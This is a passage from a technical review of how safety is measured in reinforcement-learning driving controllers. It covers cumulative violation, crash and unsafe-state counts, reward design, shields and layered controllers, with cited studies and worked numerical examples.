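Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation as

(1/d) × the average over training of max(0, C(t) − d),

where d is the cost limit and C(t) is the average episode cost of the controller as it stands after t training steps. A value of 0 means that this average never went over the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the overshoot, averaged over the whole of training, came to half the limit. Periods below the limit count as zero, so a cautious phase cannot make up for a dangerous one.

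The measure shows differences between methods that disappear by the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on a task where a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Three of them went over the cost limit during training, although all four finished within it. The average overshoot for one of the three, P3O, was larger than the limit itself. In two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the limit, but neither did a learner that ignored cost, so the limit was easy to meet and those results can't be used to judge the safety methods.

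Dividing by the limit makes tasks comparable as long as they share a limit. An overshoot of 2.5 becomes 0.1 when the limit is 25 but 1.25 when the limit is 2, the limit Huang and colleagues used for most of their tests. The formula is undefined when the limit is zero.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) divides training into epochs, which are blocks of episodes between updates of the controller, and compares the average cost of each epoch with the limit. Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost over the limit, counted after the first 30% of training. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.

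Time to safety distinguishes one long violation from many short ones, which violation frequency does not. A learner that goes over the limit once for ten epochs has the same violation frequency as one that goes over ten times for one epoch each time, but its time to safety is 10 instead of 1. A longer time to safety can be intentional. Belouadah and colleagues designed their method to make gentler corrections when small changes to the controller have a large effect on cost, because a strong correction could overshoot and reduce reward. With the humanoid robot, recovery took an average of 6.2 epochs in such situations and 2.3 where the cost responded only weakly.

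Violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training, which makes sense for judging whether a method stabilizes. But the omission makes it a poor measure of the total danger during training, because an untrained controller is likely to be least safe at the start.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, look at individual episodes instead of averages. ADRC, or active disturbance rejection control, is an engineering technique for keeping a system steady under unpredictable influences. They use it to adjust λ, the weight on cost in the Lagrangian method, because the usual adjustment reacts late and lets the cost swing above and below the limit. Their violation rate is the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, and their violation magnitude is defined as the average excess in those episodes.

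A made-up training run shows how the measures differ. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the average costs in ten successive epochs are 40, 40, 30, 20, 20, 30, 20, 20, 20 and 20.

- Cumulative violation is 0.16, because the excesses (15, 15, 5 and 5) average 4 over the ten epochs, and 4 is 16% of 25.
- Violation frequency is 1 in 7, or 14%, because only the sixth epoch exceeds the limit after the first three.
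- Time to safety for that later violation is one epoch.
- The violation rate can't be worked out from these averages. In an epoch with an average of 20, every episode may have cost 20, or half may have cost nothing and half 40. The violation rate for that epoch is 0% in one case and 50% in the other.

A controller with a lower average cost can still exceed the cost limit in more episodes. When Zhang and colleagues tested trained controllers on a simulated swimming robot, one with an average cost of 21.3 exceeded the limit in 38% of episodes, while another with an average of 22.4 exceeded it in 28%. If one bad drive is unacceptable however good the others are, the violation rate (the share of episodes that exceed the limit) is the better measure.

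In a task where a simulated racing car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, one method exceeded the cost limit of 25 in 75.26% of episodes, with a reported magnitude of 19.93. If that magnitude were the average excess over only those episodes, the method's average cost could be at most 25 + 0.7526 × 19.93 = 40.0, but the reported average is 42.57. The figures are consistent if the magnitude is an average over all episodes, including those with no excess.

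In that case, a method that exceeds the limit less often also gets a lower magnitude, even if its violations are just as severe. On the same task with PPO, the ADRC method cut the violation rate from 81% to 47% and the reported magnitude from 31.2 to 12.3, a drop of 61%. Dividing each magnitude by its violation rate gives the average excess in episodes that broke the limit, which fell by only about a third, from about 39 to 26. This calculation is rough because the published numbers are averages over five seeds that varied widely. The improvement in severity still looks real, but about half as large as the drop in reported magnitude.

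### Whether unsafe visits predict crashes

An unsafe-state count is a useful substitute for a crash count only if controllers that visit fewer unsafe states also crash less. A comparison of four lane-changing controllers in dense SUMO highway traffic gives both numbers. The four include LC2013, which is SUMO's built-in lane-change model, and two rival methods, LCD and BRL-RPF.

| Controller | Unsafe lane changes | Lane-change collisions | Average duration of a lane change |
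|---|---|---|---|
| LC2013 | 37.89% | 115 | 8.3 s |
| LCD | 12.91% | 41 | 3.4 s |
| BRL-RPF | 9.8% | 40 | 6.7 s |
| The study's own controller | 9.4% | 43 | 2.7 s |

The study's own controller has the lowest rate of unsafe lane changes but three more collisions than BRL-RPF. Both differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that the two measures conflict. If collisions happen independently of each other, chance alone typically changes the difference between two counts of this size by about 9 (the square root of 40 + 43). Each controller would have to make roughly 43,000 lane changes before the difference between unsafe rates of 9.4% and 9.8% stood out clearly from chance.

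LC2013 has about three times the unsafe rate of LCD and nearly three times as many collisions, as expected if unsafe lane changes lead to crashes. The study's own controller has an unsafe rate 27% lower than LCD's but about the same number of collisions. If collisions had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 30 instead of 43, though chance could also explain that gap. The label therefore separates a clearly dangerous controller from three better ones, but there is no evidence that it can rank those three.

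The definitions also make the comparison less direct, because unsafe lane changes are given as a percentage and collisions as a count. A controller that changes lanes more often can therefore have more collisions at the same level of risk. The study's own controller had about as many collisions as BRL-RPF. If both changed lanes equally often, the study's controller spent 60% less time doing so, and its risk per second of lane changing was more than twice as high.

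Hilleli and El-Yaniv's racing experiment offers a different kind of evidence, because their safety network handed control to the imitation network in states it labelled unsafe. Over the last two-thirds of training, a learner that started from the imitation network had 44.5 accidents per 15,000 images (about 25 minutes of driving) without the safety network and 23.3 with it. The handovers roughly halved the accidents, which suggests that accidents often followed the labelled states. This isn't proof, since handing over control at random moments might also have reduced accidents.

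The share of images that the network labelled unsafe fell during training, and so did accidents. This is only weak evidence that the label predicts crashes, because a learner that is getting better at driving will improve on almost any measure. Takeovers by the backup driver also distort this relationship. If the backup driver rescues the car every time it enters a state labelled unsafe, none of those visits leads to a crash, and the only crashes left are those with no unsafe label beforehand. Any test of whether the label predicts crashes therefore has to run with the backup switched off.

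Such a test would record whether a crash follows each visit within a set time, such as five seconds. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 visits, 20 of which end in a crash, and has another 30 crashes with no unsafe state beforehand. Then 2% of visits lead to a crash, and 60% of crashes have no unsafe state beforehand. The experimenter can compare the 2% with the crash rate after moments not labelled unsafe to see whether the label helps predict crashes. The percentage may differ between controllers. One that brakes well can often get too close but rarely hit anything, while one that brakes late may crash on half of its few visits. The experimenter therefore has to test each controller separately before using visits to decide which is safer.

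## Cumulative reward

Cumulative reward can reveal failures that crash counts and unsafe-state counts miss. A car that never leaves its parking space has no crashes and visits no unsafe states, but its cumulative reward is usually low because the reward is meant to cover everything the experimenters want from the car, including making progress. However, cumulative reward also combines safety, speed and comfort into one number, using weights the experimenters chose.

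### Discounted and undiscounted return

Learning algorithms usually maximise the discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight. Learning curves usually show the undiscounted return, which is the plain sum of rewards, and controllers can rank differently under the two measures.

Suppose a reckless controller receives 1 point per step for 100 steps and crashes in the last one, for a penalty of 15. A careful controller receives 0.9 points per step and doesn't crash. Without discounting, the careful controller has the higher return, 90 to 85. With γ = 0.99, the reckless one does, 57.9 to 57.1, because the penalty comes at the end and shrinks to 5.5 points. Maximising the discounted return would therefore favour the reckless controller, even though it looks worse on a learning curve that plots undiscounted return. A paper that reports a return should state whether it is discounted,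 with what γ, and (for a layered controller) whether the discount applies per step or per manoeuvre.

### Four quantities with one name

Papers use "cumulative reward" for at least four things: the return of a single episode, a learning curve that averages the returns of recent episodes, the sum of all rewards during training, and the average return of the finished controller in test episodes.

Suppose two learners train for 1,000 episodes each. The fast learner has a return of 0 in each of the first 100 episodes and 80 in each later one. The slow learner has a return of 0 in each of the first 500 episodes and 100 in each later one.

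| Quantity | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Return of episode 550 | 80 | 100 |
| Learning curve at episode 550 (average of the last 100 episodes) | 80 | 50 |
| Sum over all training | 72,000 | 50,000 |
| Average return of the finished controller | 80 | 100 |

The slow learner ends up with the better controller but has the lower cumulative reward. The two totals would have been equal after 2,100 episodes, and with further training the slow learner would have had the higher one. The ranking therefore depends on when the experimenter stopped training. Cumulative reward is the right measure if the car does useful work while it learns, but for a controller that trains in simulation and then stays fixed, the average reward of the finished controller matters more.

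Smoothing delays the learning curve. The slow learner overtakes the fast one in episode 501, but its smoothed curve doesn't cross the other until after episode 580. Training returns also include the effects of the learner's random exploration. In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) instead interrupted training every 10,000 steps and evaluated the current controller in ten separate episodes. With so few episodes, a controller that crashes in one drive out of ten would finish the evaluation without a crash about 35% of the time.

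### The parts of a driving reward

A typical driving reward adds up terms for progress along the route, speed, position in the lane, comfort and crashes. Two very different drives can have the same total, as in this made-up example:

| Term | Fast drive | Slow drive |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 100 | 60 |
| Speed | 20 | 10 |
| Lane position | −5 | −5 |
| Comfort | −5 | −5 |
| Crash | −50 | 0 |
| Return | 60 | 60 |

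The simulator computes all these terms anyway, so experimenters can easily report them separately.

*DriveVLM-RL* multiplies its reward terms instead of adding them. Four factors between 0 and 1 measure the car's speed, its distance from the lane centre, its heading and its steadiness. In a crash, a large negative number replaces the product. If the lane factor is 0.1 and the other three are 1, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.1. Driving at the right speed therefore can't make up for driving at the edge of the lane.

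The speed factor is 1 − |v − v*|/v_max, where v is the car's speed, v* the target speed and v_max the maximum speed. During training, models that process both images and text rate how safe the scene looks, from 0 to 1, and the target speed is this rating times the maximum. A stationary car therefore gets a speed factor of 1 in a scene rated 0, and a factor of 0 in a scene rated 1. This makes sense for training, because a car should stop for a pedestrian, but it also lets a car earn a high return by waiting, so the return is a poor measure of how far the car went.

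Comfort terms can greatly change the driving. Berducci and colleagues trained controllers to drive a simulated race car around a track, with and without comfort rewards. These rewards raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70%, and the share of time below the maximum speed from 36% to 99%. However, the comfort requirements also included a minimum speed, and the share of time above it fell from 89% to 48%. Whether the total reward improves depends on how much weight each requirement gets.

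### Counting the same crash twice

Many papers subtract a crash penalty from the reward and also report a crash rate, which counts each crash twice. Suppose the penalty is 100 per crash, and a new method raises the average return from 80 to 90 and lowers the crash rate from 15% to 5%. The old controller loses 15 points per episode to penalties on average and the new one loses 5, so both earn 95 before penalties. The whole gain in return comes from having fewer crashes, which the crash rate already measures.

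Reporting the return before penalties alongside the crash rate largely separates task performance from safety. The separation isn't perfect, because when a crash ends the episode, the car also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

The size of the penalty can determine which controller has the higher return. Suppose controller A earns an average of 100 points per episode before penalties and crashes in 10% of episodes, while controller B earns 90 and crashes in 2%. With a penalty of P points per crash, their average returns are 100 − 0.10P and 90 − 0.02P.

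| Penalty per crash | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 95 | 89 |
| 125 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 70 |

A has the higher return after penalties when the penalty P is below 125, and B does when P is above 125. Each controller drives the same way in every row, so if a paper reports only the return after penalties, the choice of P determines which controller ranks higher. The break-even penalty is A's 10-point advantage before penalties divided by its 0.08 extra crashes per episode. Reporting it is useful because readers can then decide whether avoiding a crash is worth more than 125 points.

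The break-even penalty is only as precise as the crash rates. If each rate comes from 100 test episodes, the difference of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Raising or lowering the difference by one standard error moves the break-even penalty to about 88 or 213, respectively.

### Changing the penalty in training

In the example of A and B, the penalty affects only the score. If the experimenter changes the penalty before training, the car also learns to drive differently. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov found this in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) in two simulated tasks, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. Their learner controls only the car's acceleration, while a programmed controller steers. The other drivers may yield, ignore the car or speed up as it approaches, and the learner can't know in advance which they will do.

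The reward is −50 for a collision, 0 for failing to complete the manoeuvre, and 50 × e^(−steps/50) + 10 for a successful left turn, so faster turns earn more. Tang and colleagues first tried to make the car safer by raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000. The resulting controllers were overly conservative and often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. The paper gives no collision or success rates for them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

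The reward formula makes the result unsurprising. A left turn that takes 50 steps earns about 28.4 points. If the car crashes with probability p whenever it attempts the turn, the attempt has an expected return of 28.4(1 − p) − pP, ignoring discounting, and waiting has a return of 0. Attempting the turn is therefore worthwhile only if

p < 28.4/(28.4 + P).

With a penalty of 50, the car should attempt the turn as long as it crashes less than 36% of the time. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 2.8%. A car early in training is likely to crash far more often than that, so it may settle on waiting before it has learned to make the turn.

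Tang and colleagues kept the penalty at 50 but changed the learner to maximise the average of its worst predicted outcomes, as Stachowicz and Levine's learner does. A setting α determines what share of the outcomes this average includes, from a small fraction of the worst up to all of them, which gives the ordinary average.

This also reduced collisions, but in unfamiliar traffic it could again produce a car that rarely acts. When other cars on the highway could be up to 10 m/s faster than in training, the most cautious setting (α = 0.02) had no collisions in 100 trials but completed only 2 merges. A standard learning algorithm had 3 collisions and completed 97 merges. The high success rate that Tang and colleagues claim for their cautious controllers holds for the left turn but not for these merges.

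Their reward formula for merging gives an estimate of the returns. If every successful merge took 100 steps, each would earn about 15 points. With a penalty of 50, the standard algorithm would have an average return of about 13. The cautious controller's would be about 0.3, which reflects its failure to merge in a way that its collision rate of 0% does not. With a penalty of 1,000, the standard algorithm's return would fall to about −15, so the cautious controller would rank higher despite almost never merging.

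Removing the crash penalty can have little effect. *DriveVLM-RL* retrained three methods without it and tested them on the same routes as before.

| Method | Success rate with penalty | Success rate without | Collisions per episode with penalty | Collisions per episode without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| The paper's own method | 57% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

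These differences are small compared with the variation between the three training seeds. Even without the penalty, the car had an incentive to avoid hitting other vehicles, because doing so ended the training episode and the car lost all later rewards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist neither brought a penalty nor ended the episode, and each method averaged between 476 and 608 such collisions over its training.

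### A reward curve with and without a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block in a 480 by 480 pixel square. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. A neural network receives the car's position and heading and rates eight possible directions. The learner picks one at random, with higher-rated directions more likely. The car gets a reward for each clockwise step and a penalty for each anticlockwise step. If it hits a wall, it gets another penalty and starts again.

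The shield's only input is which side of the car, if any, is less than 60 pixels from a wall. A program computed the shield in two seconds from a rough model of the car's movement and the rule that the car must never hit a wall. The 60-pixel warning distance leaves plenty of room to turn, since a car heading straight for a wall has 20 steps before it hits, and a right-angle turn takes 12 steps and about 23 pixels.

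Alshiekh and colleagues built two versions of the shield. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets it choose freely but replaces unsafe choices.

The paper plots the accumulated reward per episode. Without a shield, the reward rises during training, but the car still crashes at the end. With the shield, the reward rises faster and the car never crashes. The paper concludes that the shielded car learns more quickly.

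The curves can't show whether this is true, because the shielded car never gets the crash penalty and never has to restart. Its reward would probably be higher from the first episode even if its network had learned nothing. Plotting the reward without crash penalties would remove part of this advantage. Testing both networks with the shield switched off would show what each had learned about avoiding walls.

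The result of such a test would depend on what the learner is told about blocked actions. When the shield replaces an action, the learner has to rate a choice that the car never carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two solutions:

- The learner assigns a punishment to the blocked action. It can then learn that steering towards the wall is bad without ever hitting the wall.
- The learner gives the blocked action the reward that the replacement earned. Steering towards the wall then looks as good as turning away, because the shield turns the car in either case, so the learner has no reason to stop doing it.

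The shield has to stay on after training with either solution, because even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions.

The published curve for the shielded car comes from training without punishment. Alshiekh and colleagues report no car results with punishment, but they did test it in small grid worlds, where a robot has to visit several regions in order. In one of these, the learner could submit a ranking of three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. With this ranking, the robot found the optimal path when trained without punishment but a worse path when trained with it. In another grid world, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward, whereas a shielded one did. Large penalties seem to have interfered with learning the task, as in the driving tasks of Tang and colleagues.

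Punishing blocked actions creates two versions of the return, one with the punishments and one without. Suppose a lap earns 100 points and the shield blocks eight actions, each punished by 5 points. The learner's total is 60, but the driving earned 100. A comparison with an unshielded car should use the 100 and report the eight blocked actions separately.

### Methods that train on different rewards

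Returns are comparable only if they come from the same reward formula. In *DriveVLM-RL*'s comparison, a return of 0 is perfect under TIRL-SAC's collision-only reward, whereas a return of 100 over 1,000 steps is poor under the paper's own reward, which gives up to 1 point per step. The formulas also reward different behavior, so rescaling the returns doesn't make them comparable. ChatScene-PPO's reward is mostly about smooth driving, while ASAP-PPO's includes points for overtaking.

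Even a reward designed to leave the task unchanged can alter the returns. In potential-based shaping, the experimenter gives every state s a number Ψ(s), called its potential, and adds Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward whenever the car moves from s to s′. All the intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, so without discounting

shaped return = original return + Ψ(last state) − Ψ(first state).

Suppose the original reward is 1 for completing a lap and the potential is 10 times the completed share of the lap. A car that stops halfway has an original return of 0 and a shaped return of 5. The extra points give the learner feedback on its progress before it has ever finished a lap, but a comparison with a car that trained without them should exclude them.

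Berducci and colleagues use this kind of shaping and offer a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. In general, leaving the best policy unchanged requires the potential to be the same wherever an episode can end, since otherwise a controller could gain reward by ending in a state with a higher potential. A guarantee about the best policy also doesn't make the returns of imperfect controllers comparable.

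They therefore compared controllers by what the car did, not by training return. Their own reward ranks safety above reaching the target and both above comfort. It gives little credit for the less important requirements while the car violates a more important one. They trained with this reward and five others, then tested each controller in 50 random episodes. In one task, the car had to follow another vehicle around a track:

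| Training reward | Safe | Safe and reached the target | Also comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked requirements (their own) | 100% | 99% | 46% |
| Hand-written reward | 97% | 97% | 34% |
| Weighted sum, safety first | 82% | 81% | 37% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 74% | 73% | 35% |
| Logic formula scored over the whole episode | 94% | 12% | 6% |
| Logic formula scored over recent steps | 31% | 0% | 0% |

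The hand-written reward and the logic formula scored over whole episodes produce almost equally safe cars, but one car nearly always reaches the target and the other rarely does. Giving safety more weight raised the share of safe episodes from 74% to 82% here, but on an empty track equal weights were slightly safer (99% against 96%). Berducci and colleagues' *HPRS* (2025), a later version of this work, calls the choice of fixed weights arbitrary and notes that autonomous driving involves more than 200 rules.

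To follow progress during training, the paper also scores every controller with a common formula, giving 1 point for safety, half a point for reaching the target and up to a quarter for comfort. The paper calls this measure unbiased, but it ranks the requirements in the same order as the paper's own reward, which may favour its method. The separate percentages are more convincing because readers can weight them as they like.

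Researchers comparing safe reinforcement learning methods should let each one train on its own reward, then score all the trained controllers with one published formula on the same test episodes. A formula that none of the methods trained on is fairer than one method's own reward. If the researchers also publish the value of each term (distance, speed, lane position, comfort and crashes), readers can recalculate the ranking with other weights. Each method's own reward curve is still useful for checking whether its training has levelled off.

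A comparison can still be unfair when all methods are judged by a common score. *DriveVLM-RL* gives all its methods the same network design and observations, but ASAP-PPO and ChatScene-PPO use a different learning algorithm from the paper's own method, so their results reflect the algorithm as well as the reward. Uneven tuning can also bias the comparison. If researchers try twenty sets of weights for their own reward but take another method's weights unchanged from a different simulator, that method may score lower only because nobody adjusted its reward to the new task.

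## What a layered controller does to the measures

In a layered controller, one high-level decision can cover dozens of simulation steps. An experimenter can record crashes, unsafe states and rewards at every step or once per decision, and the results can differ for the same drive. This complicates comparisons with a controller that makes a new decision at every step.

### Counting by step or by option

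Suppose a lane change lasts 50 steps of a tenth of a second. From step 20 to step 34 the car is too close to the vehicle behind it, but it ends the manoeuvre in the middle of the new lane with a safe gap. If uₖ is 1 when the car is in an unsafe state at step k and 0 otherwise, an option of d steps can be scored in these ways:

| What the experimenter counts | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
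| Unsafe steps | u₁ + u₂ + … + u_d | 15 |
| Options with any unsafe step | max(u₁, …, u_d) | 1 |
| Options that end in an unsafe state | u_d | 0 |

Researchers can easily check only the end state of each high-level decision by accident, because high-level learners often store no intermediate states. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios*, trained a policy that picks a new low-level controller once per second, or every ten simulation steps. For each decision, their learner stores the choice, the reward and the car's observations before and after. A count of unsafe states based on those records would miss any that occurred in the nine steps between.

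A crash that ends the episode is hard to overlook, because it ends the option too. A contact is easier to miss when the car drives on afterwards, as in MetaDrive's safety task, because the car can scrape a barrier halfway through a manoeuvre and be back in its lane by the end. The code that counts violations therefore has to run at every step, whichever layer the experimenter is studying.

The rate per option also depends on option length. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a 10-step option has a 9.6% chance of containing an unsafe state, and a 50-step option has a 39.5% chance. Unsafe steps usually come in clusters, so the real difference would be smaller, but longer options would still look worse. Counting by option helps identify dangerous manoeuvres, but comparing controllers whose options differ in length requires a count per kilometre or per step of fixed duration.

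A published rate can be impossible to interpret if its unit is missing. In *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a high-level policy that sets a target point about once per second and a low-level policy that steers and accelerates ten times per second. They report a collision rate of 0.07% for one version without saying what they divided by. They probably did not divide by episodes, because one crash in their 100 test episodes would be 1%. The car crashed about once every 2.4 minutes if they divided by low-level steps, or about once every 24 minutes if they divided by high-level decisions.

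Rewards can also hide a crash inside an option. In Jin and colleagues' method, the high-level policy receives the average of the step rewards collected during an option. If nine steps earn 0.5 points each and the tenth is a crash worth −10, the average is −0.55, so the high-level policy receives only a small penalty for the crash. To prevent this, the method replaces the average with a separate violation reward whenever the car crashes or leaves the road, and immediately ends the option.

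### Discounting over options

The discounted return needs similar care, because an option can take a long time. If an option o starts in state s at step t and lasts d steps, the expected discounted return is

q(s, o) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹rₜ₊d₋₁ + γᵈV(sₜ₊d)],

where V is the expected return of continuing with the best option available when this one ends. The exponent on the last γ is the number of elapsed steps. A programmer who applies a standard learning algorithm directly to the high-level decisions gets γ there instead of γᵈ.

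This can change which route the car chooses. Suppose a car gets 1 point for reaching its destination and no other reward, and γ is 0.99.

| Route | Decisions | Steps | Return, discounted by decision | Return, discounted by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 60 | 0.980 | 0.553 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 0.961 | 0.676 |

Route B is faster, but discounting once per decision favours Route A because it has fewer decisions. A learner trained this way would tend to choose long options even when they waste time.

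If all options last equally long, discounting by decision has roughly the same effect as discounting by step with a γcloser to 1. The preferences are then consistent, but the learner gives more weight to distant rewards. With γ = 0.99, a crash a minute away keeps 55% of its weight at one decision per second, but only 0.2% at ten steps per second. Jin and colleagues' formulas multiply by γ once per high-level decision and once per low-level step, so their two layers give weight to rewards over very different lengths of road. A paper that gives a layered and a single-level controller "the same discount factor" may therefore have given them different objectives.

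De Cooman and Suykens avoid the exponent by updating their learner after every step. Each update adds the latest reward to γ times the value of continuing the current option or, if that option has ended, γ times the value of the best option now available. Each step multiplies by γ once, so d steps give γᵈ. Updating at every step also lets them combine two options of different lengths, such as a lane change and a change of speed.

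### Which layer caused the crash, or prevented it

A high-level policy might ask every few seconds to move into a lane that another car already occupies. If the low-level controller refuses each time and keeps the car in its lane, the car never crashes. It may never enter an unsafe state either, and it loses little reward if refusals carry no penalty. All three measures would then look good even though the high-level policy is poor.

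Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, suspect that something like this happened in a lane-keeping task in the racing simulator TORCS, where the car lost 200 points for leaving the road. They compared their shield with an older kind that computes the safe states in advance. In the test drive they show with the older shield, the car drove safely, but its momentum often carried it very close to the right-hand edge. They believe the learner was relying on the shield for control and had not learned the consequences of its actions.

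The training method makes it plausible that the learner relied on the shield. The older shield gives a blocked action the reward that its replacement earned, as in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' two methods, so the learner has little reason to stop steering towards the edge. Politowicz and colleagues' shield assigns the reward to the action the car took, and their car drove better. But the learner with the older shield also had to choose among five steering actions, while theirs could steer freely, which might explain some of the difference. The evidence for reliance on the shield is one recorded drive with the shield on, and a drive with it off would have been a more direct test.

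That test is one of several ways to tell the layers apart. The easiest is to log interventions. At every step, the experimenter stores the action the policy requested and the action the car carried out, then reports how many requests the safeguard changed per kilometre. If two policies use the same safeguard on the same roads, one whose requests need changing ten times per kilometre is worse than one whose requests need changing once. This count is an imperfect measure because a very cautious shield will block many harmless actions. Some safeguards also remove unsafe options before the policy chooses, so there are no refused requests to count. In that case, the experimenter can record which option the policy would have rated highest on the full list.

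Another approach is to swap one layer while keeping the other. Replacing the trained high-level policy with random choices shows how much of the result the low-level controller can achieve alone. Suppose an experimenter combines this with switching off the shield and finds these shares of test drives with a crash:

| High-level policy | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1% | 5% |
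| Random | 2% | 60% |

Training seems to have achieved almost nothing when crashes are measured with the shield on, but it cut the crash rate from 60% to 5% when they are measured with the shield off. If the trained policy had still crashed in 55% of drives without the shield, the shield would account for nearly all of the reduction to 1% with it on.

The complete controller may be safe even if the policy crashes often without the shield, because the policy may never have learned what to do in states that the shield kept it out of. The crash rate without the shield matters if the shield could fail or if someone wants to use the policy without it. Swapping a layer has a similar weakness, because two layers trained together may have adapted to each other's behavior, so a good replacement can do badly.

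After a crash, the experimenter can restore the simulation to the last high-level decision before it and try the other options. If one of them avoids the crash, the high-level policy made a poor choice. If they all lead to a crash, the experimenter can go back another decision. If no sequence of options avoids the crash, but a competent driver could have avoided it with the same steering and brakes, the low-level controller probably caused it. The other vehicles must behave the same way in each replay unless the car's actions affect them.

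### Choosing among ready-made controllers

Li, Sun and colleagues' experiment includes a swap of this kind. Their controller, H-CtRL, has nine programmed low-level controllers that plan steering and acceleration the same way but aim for different speeds, from 0 to 9 m/s. A learned high-level policy chooses one of them each second. Its reward is proportional to progress along the route, with a penalty if the episode ends early, for example through a collision.

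The tests of H-CtRL used an intersection and a roundabout, with traffic from recordings of real roads. In each of 100 episodes per map, the car had 50 seconds to turn left, turn right or go straight on. The baselines were two of the nine low-level controllers, each driving alone, and random switching among all nine.

| Map | Controller | Average return | Collision rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
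| Intersection | Always 3 m/s | 80.06 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Intersection | Always 9 m/s | 37.84 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Intersection | Random switching | 51.23 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Intersection | H-CtRL | 86.59 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Roundabout | Always 3 m/s | 73.52 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Roundabout | Always 9 m/s | 48.64 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Roundabout | Random switching | 55.13 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Roundabout | H-CtRL | 90.29 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

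Random switching and H-CtRL use the same low-level controllers, so the difference between their results comes from the high-level policy. At the intersection, learning when to switch cut collisions from 36 to 10 per 100 drives and raised completed drives from 17 to 85, which means the effect of a poor high-level policy was still visible in both counts.

The low-level controller that aims for 9 m/s crashed in more than half of its drives through the intersection, even though, like the others, it treats avoiding obstacles as a constraint on its plan. This contradicts the claim by Li, Sun and colleagues that the low-level controllers guarantee safety. They also say that these controllers become aggressive at high target speeds and compromise safety. A low-level controller's crash rate therefore needs to be measured separately, even if the controller is described as safe.

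The slow controller has the fewest collisions on both maps, although its lead at the intersection is only three drives in 100, which could be chance. It also rarely completes a drive, and at the intersection it had 0.29 collisions for every completed drive, while H-CtRL had 0.12. Their returns (80.06 and 86.59) understate the difference because the return rewards progress, and a car that is most of the way across when time runs out has already earned most of the reward.

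Some drives ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. The slow controller probably ran out of time. But the controller that aims for 9 m/s also had 32 such drives out of 100 at the intersection, which lack of speed can't fully explain. In some of them, the low-level planner may have failed to produce a usable plan, which the paper mentions as another reason for an episode to end early. The collision rate doesn't include planner failures, so evaluations of a layered controller should count them separately.

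The experiment doesn't show that switching beats every fixed speed. Li, Sun and colleagues report results for only two of the nine controllers, one slow and one very fast, and a steady 5 or 6 m/s might have done much better than either. The recorded vehicles also don't react to the learner's car, so one can drive into it where the real driver would have braked. Some collisions may therefore be due to the replay.

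### When nobody crashes

De Cooman and Suykens trained four kinds of controller on a simulated three-lane highway, with ten seeds each, and none crashed in training or evaluation. One kind sets speed and lane position directly at every step. The other three use options. The first of these uses one option at a time, the second uses a speed option and a lane-position option together, and the third, the "hybrid" version, combines a lane option with a freely chosen speed.

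The four controllers tie because the braking test restricts all of them, including the one without options. No crashes occurred in training, even when early actions were random, so the crash count can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a random one in this simulator.

The ranking therefore depended on reward and ride quality. The hybrid version had the highest average reward and the smallest variation between seeds. It and the controller without options both levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. The version with one option at a time learned much more slowly and may not have finished learning. The hybrid version took about 30% more computing time than the controller without options.

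The clearest benefit of the options was in how the car changed lanes. With options, a lane change took about 5 seconds nearly every time. Without them, the duration varied widely and the movement was often too abrupt, even though training included a term to encourage smooth control. The layered structure made it easy for the experimenters to program the lane changes, including the 5-second duration, so the high-level policy didn't have to learn them. Options also made the ride worse in two of the versions, which changed speed in fixed steps of 2 m/s and so produced small jolts.

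De Cooman and Suykens tested the four controllers in traffic from sparse to dense, and all performed about equally well overall. The hybrid version and the controller without options seemed better in traffic heavier than they were trained in. De Cooman and Suykens used the best of the ten trained policies of each kind, so the results reflect a good training run rather than a typical one.

If several controllers have zero crashes, the number of interventions can still distinguish them. In this design, that would mean reporting how often the braking test reduced a requested change and how often the emergency option took over. A controller that constantly reaches the limits of its safety rules is at greater risk if those rules turn out to be wrong.

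### Layering without built-in safety

*Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill, 2025) compares a layered controller with a single-level one, neither of which has safety rules. The learner's car starts in the far-left lane of a simulated highway. One slow car is ahead of it, and another blocks the lane to the right. To get past, it has to brake, drop behind the second car, change lanes twice and accelerate, so it loses reward for several seconds before it gains any.

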